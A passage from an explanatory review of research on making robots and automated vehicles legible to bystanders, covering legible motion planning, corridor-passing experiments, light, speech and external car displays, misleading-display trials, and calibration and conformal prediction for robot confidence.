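Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

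One possible weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The table applies this weight at three moments, assuming that both paths take the same time and that the detour reaches (1.5, 2) halfway through.

| Share of time elapsed | Relative weight | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| One half | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
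| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.69 |

If the hand swung all the way out to (10, 2), it would travel almost five times as far as necessary, and a real observer would probably think the robot had broken down. The formula would still give the right-hand cup a probability of 0.88 at that point. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path, and their planner searches for the most legible movement under the cap.

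Exaggeration also stops working when there are many possible goals. If a third cup stood between the other two, swinging to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for an outer cup, so the most legible path to the middle cup is the straight one. A robot with a longer task can also hint at its goal through the actions it chooses. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends legibility from single movements to whole plans.

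### Tests with observers and collaborators

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a person or a two-armed mobile robot called HERB reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5.

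Other participants, who knew the goal, drew the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

The predictability result did not hold for HERB, the only robot with a physical body in the study. To find out why, the team asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each described a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The model depends on what an observer considers efficient. People who don't know a robot may disagree about this, which is a serious problem when the observers are bystanders.

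One remedy is to collect people's expectations instead of assuming them. Pagliarani and colleagues propose fitting the observer model to movements that people demonstrate or endorse, then adjusting it based on when people step in to correct the robot. They add that researchers would have to check how much the result depends on whom they asked.

The team also tested how much exaggeration is useful. In a study with 297 participants, legibility rose as the dot's path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

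In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders beside a robot arm. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people took 33% less time to identify the cup with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference because the direct, predictable path was already clear enough.

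The time for the whole order did not fall significantly. Some people guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, losing part of the time they had gained. They also knew that the robot's target was one of two cups, and bystanders rarely have so few possibilities to consider.

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, although it was less efficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not need to work out the goal chose the direct movement as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. People seem to regard a movement as natural when it has just helped them. Asking people whether a robot moved as they expected may therefore be a poor way to measure predictability.

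Legible movement can also slow a task down. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot share control of a movement, and the robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred from the person's commands. This cut users' effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91).

All these planners have an explicit goal. Many newer robots learn movements from examples and may have no explicit list of goals, which makes the score hard to apply. Recent work tries to build legibility into diffusion models, which generate a movement by refining random noise step by step. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same time-weighted score.

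*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous a scene is and for relying on someone to set the amount of exaggeration by hand. The paper's approach aims to take account of the surroundings, but the time-weighted score still needs a true goal to compare with the observer's guess. If a robot has learned to "tidy the room" as a single skill, its goal at any given moment may be unclear.

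### Passing someone in a corridor

A person walking towards a robot needs to know which side it will pass on, but may not care about its final destination. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this in a laboratory corridor two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth putting stickers on easels, and a wheeled robot came towards them on each trip.

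The robot moved in five different ways. One made its destination clear, and one had no signalling. Another steered early towards a side chosen at random. The other two adapted to the person. One chose the side she seemed least likely to take, and the other exaggerated the robot's movement towards whichever side the two were already drifting to.

The researchers counted a pass as comfortable if the centres of the person and the robot stayed at least 0.8 metres apart. They measured how long before their closest approach the two were on course for such a pass. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did, and asked people to rate how competent it seemed on a nine-point scale.

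| How the robot moved | Seconds of clear passage before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated the emerging side | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Chose the side the person seemed to be leaving free | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Signalled a random side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signalled its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

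Making the destination clear was no better than giving no signal. A robot heading for the far end of a corridor shows this most clearly by going straight there, which keeps it in the other person's path. Participants complained that the robot "ignored my location". People changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on.

These results don't prove that people read the robot's intent. A robot that moves aside early creates a clear passage even if the person notices nothing, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is hard to separate from people reading the robot's intent. But people did most of the avoiding in every condition, and even moving to a random side worked much better than giving no signal, which suggests that the clear passage wasn't the only cause. Yet when the researchers asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot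 was about to go, the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. People may have responded to the movement without consciously interpreting it.

A second experiment supports this. Another 45 people walked the same corridor while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive methods still gave 2.35 and 1.78 seconds of clear passage, compared with 0.81 without a signal, although this group's ratings of the robots no longer differed. This is encouraging because many bystanders will be looking at a phone.

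Every encounter in these experiments involved one person and a robot moving at no more than 0.33 metres per second. In a crowd, a swerve that makes room for one pedestrian may put the robot in front of another. Goyal's team is now moving the system to a university building to test it with crowds.

People around a robot also see it from different viewpoints. Someone standing far to the right of the two cups would see the hand's detour mainly as movement towards her, which is much harder to judge than movement across her view. Goyal and colleagues cite planners by Nikolaidis and by Taylor that account for what a person can see. Such a planner can be used to suit a movement to one viewpoint, but people on opposite sides of a robot may need different movements.

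### Lights, heads, text and speech

A robot can avoid some of these problems by adding an explicit signal. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot. They showed 210 people online videos of it turning, starting to move, or meeting a pedestrian, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were right, roughly what random guessing among the six options would give. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written text to 88%. Combining signals did not improve accuracy over the explicit signals alone.

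People who saw no signal were usually wrong about what the robot would do, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, slightly higher than people who saw the body movements (4.2). Even when two signals contradicted each other, confidence did not fall below the level with no signal. A bystander's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has understood a robot.

People may understand a robot's signals less well in person than in an online test. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test online with 97 people and in a Munich museum with 139. A wheeled robot signalled what it was doing with either a strip of lights or a small humanoid mounted on top, which looked, pointed and spoke. Across all the messages, people chose the right meaning 65% of the time online but only 35% in the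 museum. The museum visitors had come to watch the robot, in an area screened off from distractions, so passers-by might do worse.

Across both settings, 77% of answers correctly identified that the robot was about to turn when the humanoid signalled it, compared with 33% when the lights did. The lights swept sideways like a car's indicator, and Schreiter and colleagues suggest that this convention is less clear outside traffic. Displays on driverless cars are a separate case because people see them on the road.

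People who choose the right answer in a survey may also still step the wrong way in person. Hart describes a corridor test at the University of Texas at Austin that measured what people did. The robot treated the corridor as three lanes. It began flashing a light on one side when it was seven metres from the person, and changed lanes at 2.75 metres. It always moved left, while people expected it to move right, so anyone who did not understand the light would end up in its way.

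Everyone did. The researchers then had the robot flash its light and change lanes once before it needed to, so that the person could see what the light meant. After this demonstration, about 90% of people understood it. A robot could do this for a stranger only if the corridor had enough empty space and she was watching.

People would not need to be taught a signal they already understand. In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) fitted a robot with a screen showing a virtual head that looked where the robot was about to go. The head influenced which way people walked, and they found it easier to interpret than the light. However, like the lenses in the hospital corridor, the head's eyes may lead people to think the robot can see with them.

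Two other methods show the planned path directly. A robot can project it onto the floor, or an *augmented reality* headset can draw it over the wearer's view. Researchers have tried headsets with both robot arms and mobile robots. None of the comparisons above included either method, so they can't show whether people would respond better to a projected path than to a robot's voice or head. Only the wearer can see a headset's signal, so it is of little use to bystanders, but it could suit a trained worker beside a robot arm. People can see a projection without any equipment, but bright light can wash it out and other people's feet can cover it.

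Speech gave the clearest results on video, but bystanders may not know the language or hear the robot over the noise. Pagliarani and colleagues prefer movement to added cues, and the corridor results support this for routine passing, since movement helped even distracted people. For a turn that people can't foresee from the robot's path, the evidence favours adding speech or a pointing gesture to movement over relying on lights alone.

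### Clear intent and the chance of success

A robot can make its goal obvious and still fail to achieve it. In the formula, V_G is the cost of reaching the cup, and no term represents the robot's chance of picking it up. The observer of the exaggerated path would be 76% sure that the robot was reaching for the right-hand cup whether it dropped 1% of cups or 50%.

When a person and a robot share control, legible motion can show the person that the robot has inferred the wrong goal, so the person can correct it. But a bystander doesn't know which goal is right, and a weak grip or a blocked camera may not change the robot's path. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* that a robot that always moves in the same way may look more certain than it is, and they treat hesitant motion itself as a signal.

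Clear intent might make people expect too much of a robot. In Goyal's first experiment, people rated the robot as more competent when it adapted to them in choosing which side to pass on. But a motion-capture system in the laboratory located the participants for the robot by tracking markers on their helmets. To pass a stranger as smoothly in a hospital, the robot would have to detect her with its own sensors, and the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

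## What have external displays on automated vehicles shown?

A pedestrian facing an automated vehicle mainly wants to know whether it will stop. Researchers and carmakers have tried to tell pedestrians this with an *external human-machine interface* (eHMI), which is a light, screen or sound on the outside of the vehicle, meant for other road users. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on the subject, 424 of them about pedestrians. Some of these publications report experiments on whether people walk into danger when a signal is wrong, which the studies of robots in corridors did not test.

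### What a display replaces and what it can show

In ordinary traffic, pedestrians judge whether they can cross mainly from a car's speed and distance. In doubtful cases, such as in a car park or slow-moving traffic, eye contact, a nod or a wave from the driver helps, but these signals are missing when nobody is at the wheel.

A display can show that the car is driving itself, has detected someone, is giving way or is about to move off. Some designs also instruct pedestrians, with messages such as "you may cross" or "stop". "I am giving way" is accurate as long as the car carries out its own plan, but whether "you may cross" is good advice also depends on other traffic, such as a van in the next lane or a cyclist coming up on the inside. Everyone nearby sees the same message, so advice that is right for a healthy adult can be wrong for a child who takes twice as long to cross.

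According to Tran and colleagues, earlier reviews largely agree that displays should inform people rather than advise them, although pedestrians in experiments sometimes prefer instructions. In practice, information and advice are hard to distinguish. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) note in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* that some people take a display as an instruction to cross, while others take it as a statement of what the car is going to do.

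A display can also be so neutral that its meaning is unclear. *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023) describes an experiment in Japan that used the text "UGOKIMASEN", which means that the car is not moving. Liu and Hirayama chose this text because they wanted pedestrians to stay responsible for their own decisions, partly to avoid liability for accidents. But they acknowledged that someone might think the car had broken down and needed help.

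Lights are the most common design in Tran's review, with 163 publications, followed by screens with 153. A typical light band runs along the bumper or around the windscreen and pulses when the car gives way. It uses no language, but people have to learn what it means. Text is clearer to those who can read it. Some displays use symbols from traffic lights, such as a green walking figure, and some concept cars project a zebra crossing onto the road. Another 47 publications cover humanlike designs, such as eyes that seem to look at the pedestrian. The simplest option is to flash the headlights, as many drivers do to let someone go first.

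### Benefits when the display is right

Most experiments find that displays make people feel better about crossing. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, had 40 people act as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual reality. In every scenario, an automated car gave way to the participant. In half of them, a cyan light band around the car pulsed slowly as it did so. The team did not explain the band, but it made a large difference to people's ratings:

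| Rating | No display | Light band | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 |
| How understandable the car was (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.55 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the display, after excluding variation explained by other factors. By convention, a value of 0.14 or more counts as large.

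These results look much better than those from the Munich museum, where visitors often misread the lights on a wheeled robot. A pulsing band on a car that is slowing down has fewer plausible meanings. However, Colley's participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right.

Participants' behaviour changed less than their ratings. Pedestrians did not step out significantly sooner when the band was on. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds earlier with the band than without it, and cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later. The car gave way every time, so the extra trust was always justified. The experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the band just as much if it had been wrong.

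Liu and Hirayama found similar benefits with a real car. They hid a driver behind mirror film in the left-hand seat of a Toyota Prius, so that the car looked empty, and had 32 people aged 23 to 68 cross in front of it in an underground car park. The text made the car's intention easier to understand, increased trust and reduced hesitation, compared with an apparently driverless car without a display. These effects were medium to large, at 0.64 to 0.69 standard deviations.

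The researchers then explained the display in writing and demonstrated it. People found the car even easier to understand and predict, though their trust did not rise significantly. After the explanation, none of their ratings differed significantly from their ratings of a car with a visible driver who waved them across. But everyone met the four versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The car also never exceeded 8 km/h, and pedestrians who encounter such a car on the street will not have had the display explained and demonstrated to them first.

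In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, pedestrians trusted a vehicle with a humanlike display more than one whose display resembled conventional road signs. The designers aimed to increase trust, but whether the added trust helps pedestrians depends on how often the vehicle does what its display indicates.

### When the light comes on and the car keeps going

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what people do when the display is wrong. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, each made 50 crossings of a virtual single-lane road, on foot, in a walk-in simulator in Leeds. Each time, a car came round a bend at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). A bright white band around the car pulsed when the car was giving way. Participants had read in the consent form that a lit band meant the car was giving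 way, and that a car with its band off might or might not stop.

The crossings came in blocks of 12. In each block, the car gave way six times with the band on and twice with it off, and drove on four times with the band off. After three blocks, in trial 37, the band came on and the car drove on without slowing. A fourth block of normal crossings followed, and then a second failure in trial 50. For half the participants, the band normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after.

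The team excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping. In the first failure trial, 19 of the remaining 53 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Only four people had been on the road in any of the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove on. Nearly everyone had walked to the kerb and stopped there. When the band lit up, some set off at once and noticed too late that the car was not slowing. Others stepped back in time. A few were more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them.

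It is harder to say how unreasonable this was. Before the first failure, participants had seen the band light up 18 times in the main trials, and it had been right every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of an error from such a record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives a chance of 1 in 20.

That is far too high for a real road. If being hit is a thousand times as bad as waiting a few seconds, stepping out because of the light alone makes sense only when the chance of an error is below about 1 in 1,000. Eighteen crossings are too few to establish that the chance is that low. But participants had also read that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and they knew that a simulated car could not injure them. As with the staged fire, they may have been partly trusting the experimenters.

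On a ten-point scale, average trust fell to about 2 in the failure trials. It recovered as soon as people met a working display again, though not completely. The group with the early light trusted the car less in the fourth block than in the third. In the other group, the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Both groups stepped out later than before. Some lasting loss of trust was appropriate, because by Laplace's rule one error in 19 displays raises the estimated chance that the next display will be wrong from 5% to nearly 10%.

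In the second failure, none of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 in the late-light group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an early light encourages people to set off before the car brakes. In the first failure, the timing had made no difference. The team suggests that the early light gave people time to check whether the car was really slowing, and that people had learned to do this from the first failure. People used to a late light could not check it and still benefit from it. If this is right, a signal should come early enough for people to compare it with the robot's movement. However, the explanation is speculative and rests on five people.

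Holländer and colleagues had already tried something similar in virtual reality with 18 people. Their car displayed a green walking figure when it would stop and a yellow hand when it would not. For nine participants, the display contradicted the car's movement once, in the ninth of 12 crossings. Some of them saw the green figure while the car drove on, and the others saw the hand while the car stopped. All nine waited, and those facing a stationary car said they did so because of the hand. People seem to have crossed only when the car both showed the green figure and stopped.

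This looks more reassuring than the Leeds result, but only four or five people saw the dangerous version. If each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that nobody did. Ratings of safety, trust and confidence fell sharply after the mismatch and recovered in the next trial. At the end, only two of the nine said that the car had not behaved as they expected, and people can't learn much from a failure they don't recognize.

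*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* points out that people can rely on a display so much that they neglect how the vehicle is moving, or distrust it and use it less. Designers should give more weight to preventing overreliance, because a pedestrian who walks in front of a moving car may be killed, while one who waits in front of a stopped car loses a few seconds.

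Displays can also change how safe people feel about a car that is not stopping. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online study in which 149 people saw a smaller and a larger automated vehicle in a space shared by cars and pedestrians. Some vehicles had a moving light pattern that signalled yielding, some had a static light and some had none. People felt safer with the moving pattern even when the vehicle did not give way. They were more willing to cross in front of the smaller vehicle. Ratings from an online study don't show that anyone would have stepped out, but these are consistent with the Leeds experiment.

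### Whom is the car stopping for?

A display can mislead people even when it is working correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal that it is yielding because it is about to stop for a pedestrian further along the road. Someone nearer to the car may think the signal is meant for them.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a one-lane road, with cars queuing at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right. The first drove past to join the queue. The second always slowed down, in 24 of every 30 trials to give way to the participant and in the other six only to join the queue.

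Each participant did 30 trials without a display, 30 with a cyan light band and 30 with flashing headlights. The display came on whenever the second car began to slow, whatever the reason, and participants were not told what it meant. The analysis left out one participant, whom the car hit in nearly every trial where it was heading for the queue. The table shows how often the remaining participants set off while the second car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was least clear.

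| Display | Set off when the car was giving way | Set off when it was joining the queue | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

People could partly tell from the car's movement whether it was giving way, since they set off about twice as often when it was. The flashing headlights made them more willing to set off in both cases. Each display had 174 queue trials, and the car hit someone in about 6% of those with flashing headlights and about 1% of the others. All 14 collisions involved the same five people, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the difference between the flashing headlights and the other two conditions was statistically significant.

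The light band had almost no effect on when people crossed. But in Kaleefathullah's experiment, where participants had read what a similar band meant, it led a third of them into the road. Lee and colleagues conclude that people act on a conspicuous signal only if someone has explained it or they already know it from experience. For example, British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although this is not an officially accepted use. A signal that people don't understand may therefore have little effect, good or bad. People who understand it save time by acting on it, but are also exposed to its errors.

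Participants became more careful with experience. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks. As the trials went on, people also waited longer before crossing in front of a car that flashed its headlights and was in fact giving way. Lee and colleagues mention a consistent finding by Sheppard and colleagues that drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable, pay more attention to how other cars move than British drivers, who depend heavily on the indicators. People can evidently learn how far to rely on a signal, but they learn by making errors. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights came in the first or second queue trial of a block, and a bystander's first encounter with a new kind of robot is more like those trials than the later ones.

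### Several cars at once

On streets with more than one lane, a car can stop and truthfully signal that it is giving way while the car in the next lane drives on. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether linking the cars' displays would help. Thirty-two people crossed a two-lane road in virtual reality, three times without displays, three times with separate displays and three times with linked ones.

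With separate displays, each automated car that stopped projected a green zebra crossing onto its own lane, whatever was happening in the other lane. With linked displays, one car signalled for all of them. It projected a red crossing when it stopped and changed it to green only when the other lane was safe too. An animated Wi-Fi symbol was meant to show that the cars were communicating. Half the participants had received an explanation of the idea beforehand.

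People felt safer with either kind of display than without one, but they were not measurably safer. Out of 96 crossings in each condition, there were 7 collisions without displays, 10 with separate displays and 12 with linked ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the displays may have had no effect on collisions, but the result does not support the hope that linking them prevents accidents. All the collisions happened in the second lane. The team had left out automatic emergency braking, which would probably have prevented some of them on a real road.

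Participants said afterwards that they had misjudged distance or time in 13 of the 29 collisions, partly because of the limits of virtual reality. In 10, they said they had assumed that the vehicles, particularly automated ones, would stop or at least slow down for them. Only three collisions came from misreading a display, all of the separate kind. Two people thought the green crossing covered the whole road when it covered only the first lane, and the third thought the separate displays were linked.

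The red crossing confused people in a different way. Some refused to step out while it was red. Others took it as a reminder to be alert, as the designers intended. Still others saw a zebra crossing and a stationary car and walked despite the colour. They probably disagreed because people associate zebra crossings with permission and red with prohibition.

External displays can be as confusing when there are several pedestrians as when there are several cars. If a car uses a light to show that it is giving way to a person on the left, someone on the right sees the same light and has to guess whether it applies to her. Researchers have proposed displays aimed at one person at a time. In the 2026 review by Tran and colleagues, 13 publications deal with this approach, and another 43 deal with several pedestrians or several vehicles.

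### Do displays add anything to movement?

Critics of eHMIs argue that the displays add little because people already get what they need from a vehicle's speed and distance. In several early trials with hidden drivers, pedestrians read the movements of an apparently empty car much as they read those of an ordinary one. Lau and colleagues describe a field study by Clamann and colleagues in which a display had no effect on people's willingness to cross. They also describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues, using a realistic vehicle, in which people relied mainly on the vehicle's movement when the display contradicted it.

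Supporters of displays reply that movement is sometimes ambiguous. Colley and colleagues point out that a car's braking can have as many meanings as a robot's hesitation. A display can also show things that braking cannot, such as whether the car is driving itself and whether it is about to set off again.

Lee's data suggest that the critics are right about when most people crossed, and the supporters about the period in between. Most people crossed either while the second car was still more than 39 metres away (41% to 47% of trials) or once it had nearly stopped, and in both cases the car's movement and distance were enough for them to decide. The display affected crossings between those two moments, but only if it was familiar.

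A misleading display is also most harmful here, because people have little other information. In that middle stretch, the flashing headlights raised crossings by 13 percentage points when the car was giving way and by 6 points when it was not. Crossing sooner when the car gives way saves a pedestrian a few seconds, and it would take a great many such savings to make up for one collision. In Tran's two-lane experiment, people with separate displays set off 2.3 seconds sooner than people without any.

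Neither side has much evidence from real streets. Only ten publications in Tran's review deal with automated vehicles in actual deployment or on-road tests. Results also seem to depend on the type of study. Virtual-reality experiments tend to show clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes have given more mixed results. The reviewers decided against combining all the results statistically because researchers often used the same name for different measures.

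They suggest asking when a display is needed, and for whom, instead of whether cars need one at all. They compare displays to the audible signals at pedestrian crossings. These were controversial at first, even among organisations of blind people in the United States, and opponents feared that people would rely on them too much. The debate later shifted to which crossings should have them and what they should sound like. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but an audible signal goes with a traffic light that applies to all the cars at the crossing, whereas a car's display covers only that car.

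### Taking advantage of cars that give way

Another worry is that people will exploit cars that always stop for them. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver always swerves, an opponent who knows this can win every time by driving straight.

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes the risk that the driver is distracted or stubborn. If being hit is a thousand times as bad as waiting, even a 1 in 200 chance that the driver won't brake is enough to keep her on the kerb. She doesn't have this reason to wait if she knows that a car will always brake. If many people reason this way, an automated car could hardly move on a busy street, and sooner or later some of them will step out too close for it to stop.

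A display that signals yielding probably contributes little to this, because it normally comes on only after the car's software has decided to give way. A pedestrian's advantage before then comes from knowing that the car is automated and believing that automated cars always stop. She could learn that the car is automated from an empty driver's seat or a lamp that marks it as self-driving. Many people may already believe that automated cars always stop, since that belief led to a third of the collisions in Tran's two-lane experiment.

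None of these experiments was designed to measure exploitation. Tran's review mentions field studies in which people honked at automated vehicles or harassed them. It also describes a General Motors patent under which a car would respond to hostile road users first with lights and sounds, then by changing its route, and could finally notify the authorities. A car that sometimes did not yield would be harder to exploit, but it would also be more dangerous to people who made an honest mistake.

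### Displays that show doubt

Nearly all the displays in these experiments show what the car has decided but not how sure it is. This seems to be true of the field more widely. Tran and colleagues sorted 620 publications by message, colour, timing, position and many other features. Their message category covers intentions, warnings, identification and the state of the vehicle. Fourteen of the publications deal with malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems, but the scheme has no category for displays that show uncertainty or a failure to detect someone.

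The red crossing in the linked-display experiment comes closest to signaling a limitation. It meant, in effect, that the car had stopped but could not confirm that the other lane was safe. In one of the three scenarios it stayed red throughout, even when gaps in the traffic were long enough to cross. The designers thought a real system might do this when its connection to other vehicles was weak. Six of the 12 collisions with linked displays happened in that scenario, so the constant warning did not keep people out of the second lane.

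A light that means "I have detected you" could provide similar information by staying off. Tran's review includes research on displays that show what a car has perceived, as well as what it intends. But a pedestrian would notice the missing light only if she knew to expect one, and on a street with many kinds of car she would not know which ones had the light. The car could not warn her that it had failed to detect her, either, because, like the humanoid in the hospital corridor, it may have no uncertainty to display about someone its sensors have missed.

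## Does a robot know its own limits well enough to report them?

A robot's signal about its limitations or uncertainty is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. A car can't signal uncertainty about a pedestrian its sensors have missed, for example. If a delivery robot's amber light means "unsure" but its software often gives wrong estimates with high confidence, people may be worse off with the light than without it.

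A robot's fixed limits, such as its payload, its top speed and the areas its cameras don't cover, are the easiest to report because the manufacturer knows them and the robot doesn't have to estimate them. Faults that the robot's own checks detect, such as a camera that has stopped sending images or a motor that is overheating, are nearly as easy to report, but engineers have to think of a fault before they can write a check for it.

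Moment-to-moment uncertainty is much harder for a robot to report accurately. It can't look up whether a dark patch on the floor is a bag or a shadow, or whether its next grasp will hold. Its software has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and that estimate can also be wrong.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a check on such estimates. Before each action, the robot would predict a pessimistic value for its safety margin, for example how far the force of a contact will stay below a safe limit. In trials, the real margin should fall below the prediction in only a small, agreed share of cases. The robot should act only if the pessimistic margin is positive, and otherwise switch to a fallback its designers chose in advance. The method needs predictions that match what happens, and the learned software in many newer robots does not automatically provide them.

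### Why a robot's confidence need not match its success rate

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Roboticists call a network that controls a robot a *policy*. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector of the same name, reports that these policies can succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but succeed in only 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones.

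Some policies produce a number that looks like confidence. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, splits each movement into seven parts, such as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper. For each part, it assigns a probability to every setting and picks the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen settings and compared the result with how often the robot succeeded. A robot is *calibrated* if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts where it reports 80% confidence.

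The probability a network gives an action may not match the robot's chance of success, because the network learns to predict what a human demonstrator would do next, not whether the task will succeed. If the gripper closes beside a bottle and misses it, the network may still give a probability of 95% to moving to the rack, because that move always followed a closed gripper in the demonstrations. *SAFE* shows OpenVLA making this kind of mistake in simulation, missing an object and then moving to put it down anyway. The probability can also be lower than the chance of success. If there are two equally good ways round a cup, they may each get a probability of 50%, although the robot would succeed either way.

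Zollo and Zemel tested several policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. OpenVLA's confidence became a better guide to success until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. After knocking over a bottle, a policy can still assign high confidence to its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Engineers can also fit a curve that converts raw scores into success rates, as *VLAConf* (2026) does for estimates made before and during a task.

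But calibration alone isn't enough. A robot that succeeds 58% of the time could report 58% before every attempt and be perfectly calibrated, but people wouldn't know which attempts were more likely to fail. It would lack what Lee and See call resolution. A common measure of resolution is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

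*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA's raw confidence on 100 simulated cases, where it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Godwin then retrained the policy on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that its confidence would be higher in the successful ones. The score rose to 0.73, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. The fall may be due to chance, but the risk is real because changing a policy's confidence can also change its movements. A simple readout of the network's internal activity scored 0.64 without changing the movements. The test was too small to establish that retraining was better than the readout.

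### How conformal prediction turns scores into a guarantee

Engineers can still use an unreliable confidence score if they check it against past cases. *Conformal prediction* is a method for doing this. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example in robotics, a planner called KnowNo that is built around a large language model. For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability.

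1. Engineers collect calibration cases, say 99, and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each case, they calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. They choose an error target, say 10%, and put the scores in order. The threshold is the score at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
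4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and two other options 0.10 and 0.05. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks. A robot that always took the most likely option would have chosen the plastic bowl without asking.

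If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the options the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the robot keeps the correct option.

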